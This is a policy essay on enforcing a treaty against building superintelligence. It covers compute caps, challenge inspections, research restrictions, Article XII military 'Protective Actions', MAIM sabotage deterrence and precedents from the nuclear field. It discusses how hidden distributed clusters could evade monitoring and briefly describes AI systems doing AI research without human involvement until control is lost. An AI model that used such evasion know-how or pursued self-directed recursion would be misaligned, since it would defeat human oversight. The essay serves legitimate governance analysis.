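Under MIRI's timetable for combining these sources, governments would register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. By MIRI's calculations, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run. But the calculations assume that each cluster works alone, and ten hidden clusters of 1,000 chips that could train together efficiently would finish in about a tenth of the time one would take.

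If the evidence pointed to a particular building in another country, a member could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That would make it hard to remove even a small cluster. But each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, so investigators would have to rule out nearly all the ordinary warehouses and supermarkets first.

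A more serious weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but blocking is much harder there because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Even so, no member of that convention appears ever to have requested such an inspection. A country that blocked an inspection would at least attract suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own satellites and spies. The draft also permits force as a last resort.

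### Why MIRI would restrict research

If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a violator needs, inspectors will eventually lose track of those chips. MIRI therefore wants to slow algorithmic progress as well. Its proposed treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could continue working on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

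Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this restriction is enforceable because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to developing the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

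That argument is reasonable for research at the largest companies, which needs thousands of chips and cannot easily continue in secret. It is weaker for ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of it. They cite as a precedent the American restrictions on cryptography, which treated encryption as a munition until 1996. But that precedent is discouraging, because the encryption program PGP spread around the world while the restrictions were in force.

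The research restrictions could be useful even if they were temporary and missed some discoveries. If they slowed the yearly fall in required compute from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 10,000-chip requirement would take 5.7 years to fall to 1,000 chips, instead of 2.1. Nobody has shown that the restrictions would have an effect of that size, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work.

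### Surveillance, cost and political will

MIRI's treaty would give governments a lot of information about private citizens, including who owned small clusters of chips and where leading researchers worked. Inspectors could also examine a developer's code and training data. An authoritarian government could use these powers against its critics, and a democratic one might keep them after the danger had passed.

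Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates this risk, but argue that superintelligence would create a greater one. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow and sharing control of them among countries.

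Their reply will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt that will think they are accepting definite surveillance for protection against a speculative danger. The objection also gets stronger as the cap falls. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres is like inspecting power stations, but a search for clusters of 16 chips would reach into universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

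The losses would also be large. MIRI acknowledges that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that investors would suffer. To limit the damage, MIRI would let owners keep their chips and run existing models on them. A stricter treaty would destroy the chips, so a country that left might need a decade to rebuild its capacity. MIRI rejects this for now because it thinks inspectors can monitor the chips well enough. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about how hard hidden clusters are to find, that judgement may be too optimistic.

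The most common objection is that governments would never agree to any of this. MIRI answers that many policies seem politically impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure with AI, begin tracking chips at home, and warn each other before large training runs. They would test inspection methods together before agreeing to any limits.

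These early steps would be useful even if the treaty never followed, because a government that had already counted its chips could enforce a cap much sooner. But waiting for a crisis to create the political will is risky, because someone might already have trained a dangerous model by then. Scher and colleagues warn that regulators would then have to control who ran that model as well as who trained new ones. Running the model would take fewer chips than training it did, and controlling who ran it would require far more intrusive monitoring.

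## Military force against data centres

Inspectors can shut down a data centre only if its host government lets them in. If the government refuses, MIRI's draft treaty would let other countries destroy the machines. Other writers want governments to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage even without a treaty. No country appears to have attacked a data centre to enforce an AI rule, so the evidence about physical attacks comes from a war in the Gulf and from attacks on nuclear sites.

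### From an airstrike to Article XII

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine in March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He proposed a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as algorithms improved, with no exception for militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was what it took to prevent large training runs.

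Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its writers offer as an illustration, admitting that they are not well versed in international law. Article XII turns the airstrike into a procedure. A member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as:

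- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

The member may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, disable the facilities or destroy the hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

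Under the draft treaty, one member can decide alone that its evidence is credible and attack without a vote. The treaty's executive council reviews the action afterwards. The exception for emergencies could cover most cases. Ten thousand H100s need only about three days to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so a government that discovered such a run would have no time to see whether visa bans worked. It also would not have to show that the run could produce a superintelligence, because anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build one.

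A state leaving the treaty must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it after it left if they had evidence of a forbidden project.

Article XII in the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues is almost word for word the same as in the If Anyone Builds It draft, but different countries would review the attacks. The draft's council has the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and decides most matters by majority. The paper's council starts with only the United States and China, so each would help judge the other's attacks. The councils also differ on inspections, which can remove the reason to bomb a building by clearing it. The larger council could order an inspection by majority vote, whereas in the paper either country could block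 one.

Arms treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think their proposed agreement depends on it, especially with governments that wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Stating the threat also lets them set limits on it. But many governments would hesitate to sign a document that forbids them to retaliate when a rival bombs their territory, and those that refused would be the ones the treaty most needed to restrain.

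### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) describe a form of deterrence that could start without a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it. Each would prepare to sabotage the other's project. Knowing this, both would expect a bid for dominance to fail, and neither would make one.

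They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would attack a rival's project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that countries may drift into mutual sabotage by default, and that it would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects.

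The plan relies on AI projects being easy to damage. The largest data centres are hard to bury because of their size and the heat they give off, and a developer that hardened its sites would lose time to its competitors. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to preserve this vulnerability, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept themselves vulnerable by limiting missile defences in 1972. They also want states to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reviews the steps and expresses doubt that most of them would work.

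| Step | What a state does | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project or steals the model to narrow the gap | The rival keeps working |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly interferes with training | Engineers notice and return to an earlier saved copy |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disables chips or their power supply | Staff switch machines off before the damage spreads |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres with missiles or drones | The rival has other sites, or retaliates |
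| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | The conflict becomes a general war |

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks and his co-authors, favours less escalatory measures and suggests that states develop better cyberattacks to avoid needing missiles. It also suggests building data centres away from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

### Red lines that are hard to see

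A government threatening sabotage has to tell its rivals what would provoke it. The main example from Hendrycks and his co-authors is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They think a state could get from there to superintelligence so quickly that it would either turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one or lose control of what it had built.

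In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast a missile launch, which the other side can see and cannot mistake for anything else, with the automation of research, which happens gradually. A developer might automate a little more of the work each month, and no single month would look like a reason for war. Foreign spies would know even less than the developers, who, according to MIRI, cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task and often improve a model after training it.

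*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that states could demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would be threatening to attack if a rival crossed a line, but could not tell whether the rival had crossed it without the inspections that the threat is meant to secure. To avoid this, the state might have to threaten something unrelated to the suspect project, which most governments would regard as blackmail.

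Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that rivals would have time to act, because in most forecasts recursive AI self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals have not defined "devastating", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

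The grid is a weak comparison. Its survival may have other causes. A blackout is also obvious, so the American government could be vague about how large a blackout would provoke it. A government watching a foreign AI developer might be unsure both what the limit is and whether the developer has crossed it.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to observe. This is an improvement for large sites, but MIRI's treaty sets the cap so low that a cluster far too small for satellites to find could exceed it. Even if investigators found the cluster, it might be in the middle of a city.

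### Delaying a project or defeating it

An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may still have its model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A full saved copy of a training run is several times larger but still easy to keep in another country. If the developer has enough chips elsewhere, it can resume training from the last saved copy.

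MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than defeat it. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, which probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the AI war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. Those games show what the players expected, not how a real attack would go.

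A simple calculation shows when delay turns into defeat. Suppose a project needs T months of work, and a rival attacks every k months and destroys d months of work each time. The project then takes about:

months to finish = T ÷ (1 − d ÷ k)

If an attack every six months destroys two months of work, a 24-month project takes 36 months. If each attack destroys five months of work, the project takes 12 years, and if each destroys six, it never finishes. To cause a delay of many years, the attacker would have to keep finding the project and damaging it almost as fast as the developer could repair it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer delayed by a year could resume with a third as many chips, at a site that was harder to find.

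Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, that even if attacks work, threatening them gives a government little reason to halt its AI project. A government that halts loses the project anyway, while one that carries on loses it only if it is attacked. MIRI concludes that the attacker would have to threaten further punishment, beyond the loss of the project, and that this is much more dangerous than merely making the project fail.

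Their argument is too strong in one respect. A government that gives up a forbidden project can keep its data centres and use them for permitted work, while a government whose data centres are bombed loses both. The more valuable the permitted work, the more the government has to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja instead reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that will not stop, because the rival would have to spend money on protecting its sites, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing every request for inspection. That is plausible, but slowing a race is not enough for someone who believes that one finished superintelligence would kill everyone.

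### The risk of war

Sabotage could provoke the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might choose to risk American dominance rather than bomb a data centre in Texas, and if American officials expected that, China's threat would not restrain them. They might even promise massive retaliation and conceal their projects, which would make sabotage harder and surprise more likely.

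Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They argue that frightened states will consider sabotage with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and better communication make panic less likely. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as coercive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor.

Proponents of deterrence are right that governments would be tempted to attack rivals' data centres even without their theory. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also accepts that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation. But it points out that deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and hardly any government now treats a large training run as a threat to its survival. A leader who had never accepted the theory would see an attack on a data centre as a missile strike on a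 commercial building. The paper also expects any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a rival has to monitor.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach would be safer if both governments kept their word. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary limits without enforcement, and see sabotage as the pressure that would bring them to negotiate. How governments have responded to past attacks is some evidence of whether sabotage would do that or make them hide their work.

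### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and a loss of power. Water from its fire-fighting systems damaged more equipment.

Amazon divides its Emirati operation into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack badly disrupted two of them, and banks, payment companies and other businesses in the region reported outages. Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time because the damage was physical. It advised customers to restore their data from backups and move their work to its data centres in other parts of the world.

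Iran attacked in wartime retaliation, not to enforce an AI rule, and it had not first warned any developer to stop a training run. The attack therefore shows that data centres are vulnerable, but it provides no evidence on whether threatening such an attack would deter anyone. If anything, the vulnerability is more striking because the Emirates' air defences stopped most of the drones and missiles that Iran fired at the country.

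Customers who had copies of their data could continue at another data centre, often one run by the same company. A developer training a very large model would find it harder to move, since few data centres have ten thousand suitable chips to spare, but smaller projects could move in days. The attacked buildings also served customers who had nothing to do with the war, and a government that bombed a commercial data centre to stop one training run would cut off many other customers.

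### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. The raid succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never got plutonium from the reactor. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a determined secret programme based on enriched uranium.

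Iraq's secrecy worked for almost ten years. When the Gulf War began in 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's survey of the war. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, so defenders of the 1981 raid can argue that it delayed one, though no one can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor.

Inspectors did more than earlier bombing to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq obstructed them, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it in response. Scher and colleagues cite that campaign as a precedent for Article XII. The precedent is awkward because the inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for four years. Without them, foreign governments could not tell whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Investigators established after the 2003 invasion that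 it had not.

Iran's nuclear sites were much better protected than Osirak. Israel began attacking them on 13 June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. President Trump declared them obliterated. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July, and the inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

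Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They had other reasons too, but the second war suggests that the first had not resolved the dispute over the nuclear programme. The Iranian case is much better evidence that states will attack a project they fear than that the threat of attack will make a rival give it up.

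Bombing does not always lead a country to rebuild its programme in secret. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no good public evidence that Syria tried to replace it. Syria had relied on North Korean help and could not easily build another. Many countries would be in the same position with AI chips. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but a country that lost ten thousand Nvidia chips would have to buy or smuggle new ones. An attack combined with a cut-off of supplies could set such a country back for years. It would work less well against China, which makes its own chips, and it would give every developer a reason to spread its chips among smaller sites.

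### Self-defence before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51 and on the argument that superintelligence would develop so fast that states may have to act in self-defence before an attack occurs.

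Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Those who read Article 51 literally think it must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept force against an imminent attack, and often cite the *Caroline* dispute of 1837, in which British forces crossed into the United States and burned a private steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

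A training run would rarely meet that test. It is not itself an attack, and the people running it may not intend one. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, with American support. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted force against imminent threats, but concluded that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

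MIRI could answer that these rules assume the victim survives the first attack. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to exercise the right of self-defence, so the last safe moment to act might come during training or before it. This is a serious argument for changing the law. But accepting it under current law would let any government bomb a foreign laboratory based on its own forecast, and governments make bad forecasts, as they did about Iraq in 2003.

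A treaty could partly solve the problem, since its members would agree in advance to accept Protective Actions on their territory. That consent would be legally doubtful if a government withdrew it just before a strike. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented, and the UN Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. The lawful route to using force against those countries would be through the Security Council. The United States and China could probably win a vote there against a small country if Russia, Britain and France did not object, but either could veto action against itself.

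MAIM has another legal problem because it depends on threats. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. Espionage and minor cyberattacks probably don't count as force, but many lawyers think a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did, does.

### A private firm with a government behind it

If a government runs the forbidden project, other states know whom to threaten, and that government can order its engineers to stop. But the government may also have an army, and perhaps nuclear weapons. A private firm has neither, so it is much easier to defeat. However, its data centre is in some country, so bombing it means using force against that country as well.

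International law does not normally hold a government responsible for what a company does within its borders. The government becomes responsible if it directs or controls the work, and it must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The United States has gone further and claimed a right to attack armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them, an argument it used to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject this doctrine. The Syrian case also differs from a strike on a data centre, because Islamic State had already carried out armed attacks and an AI developer would not have.

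Putting pressure on the host government would usually be better than attacking the data centre. The government can send police or cut off the electricity, and it would probably do either before letting a foreign air force destroy a building on its soil. Sanctions on the firm and its suppliers, as in ZTE's case, could also stop the work without force. Force becomes a serious option only if the host knowingly protects the firm or has lost control of the area around the data centre. In the first case, the attacker would be confronting a state as well as a firm. In the second, Hendrycks and his co-authors concede that deterrence has little value against extremists or rogue regimes with large numbers of chips, and they rely on export controls to keep chips away from them.

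Amazon's damaged data centres were American-owned, stood in two Gulf states and served customers from many more countries. A government that bombed a similar site to stop one tenant's training run would have to justify the strike to all of these countries, including the owner's, whose government might have been willing to make the owner switch the machines off.
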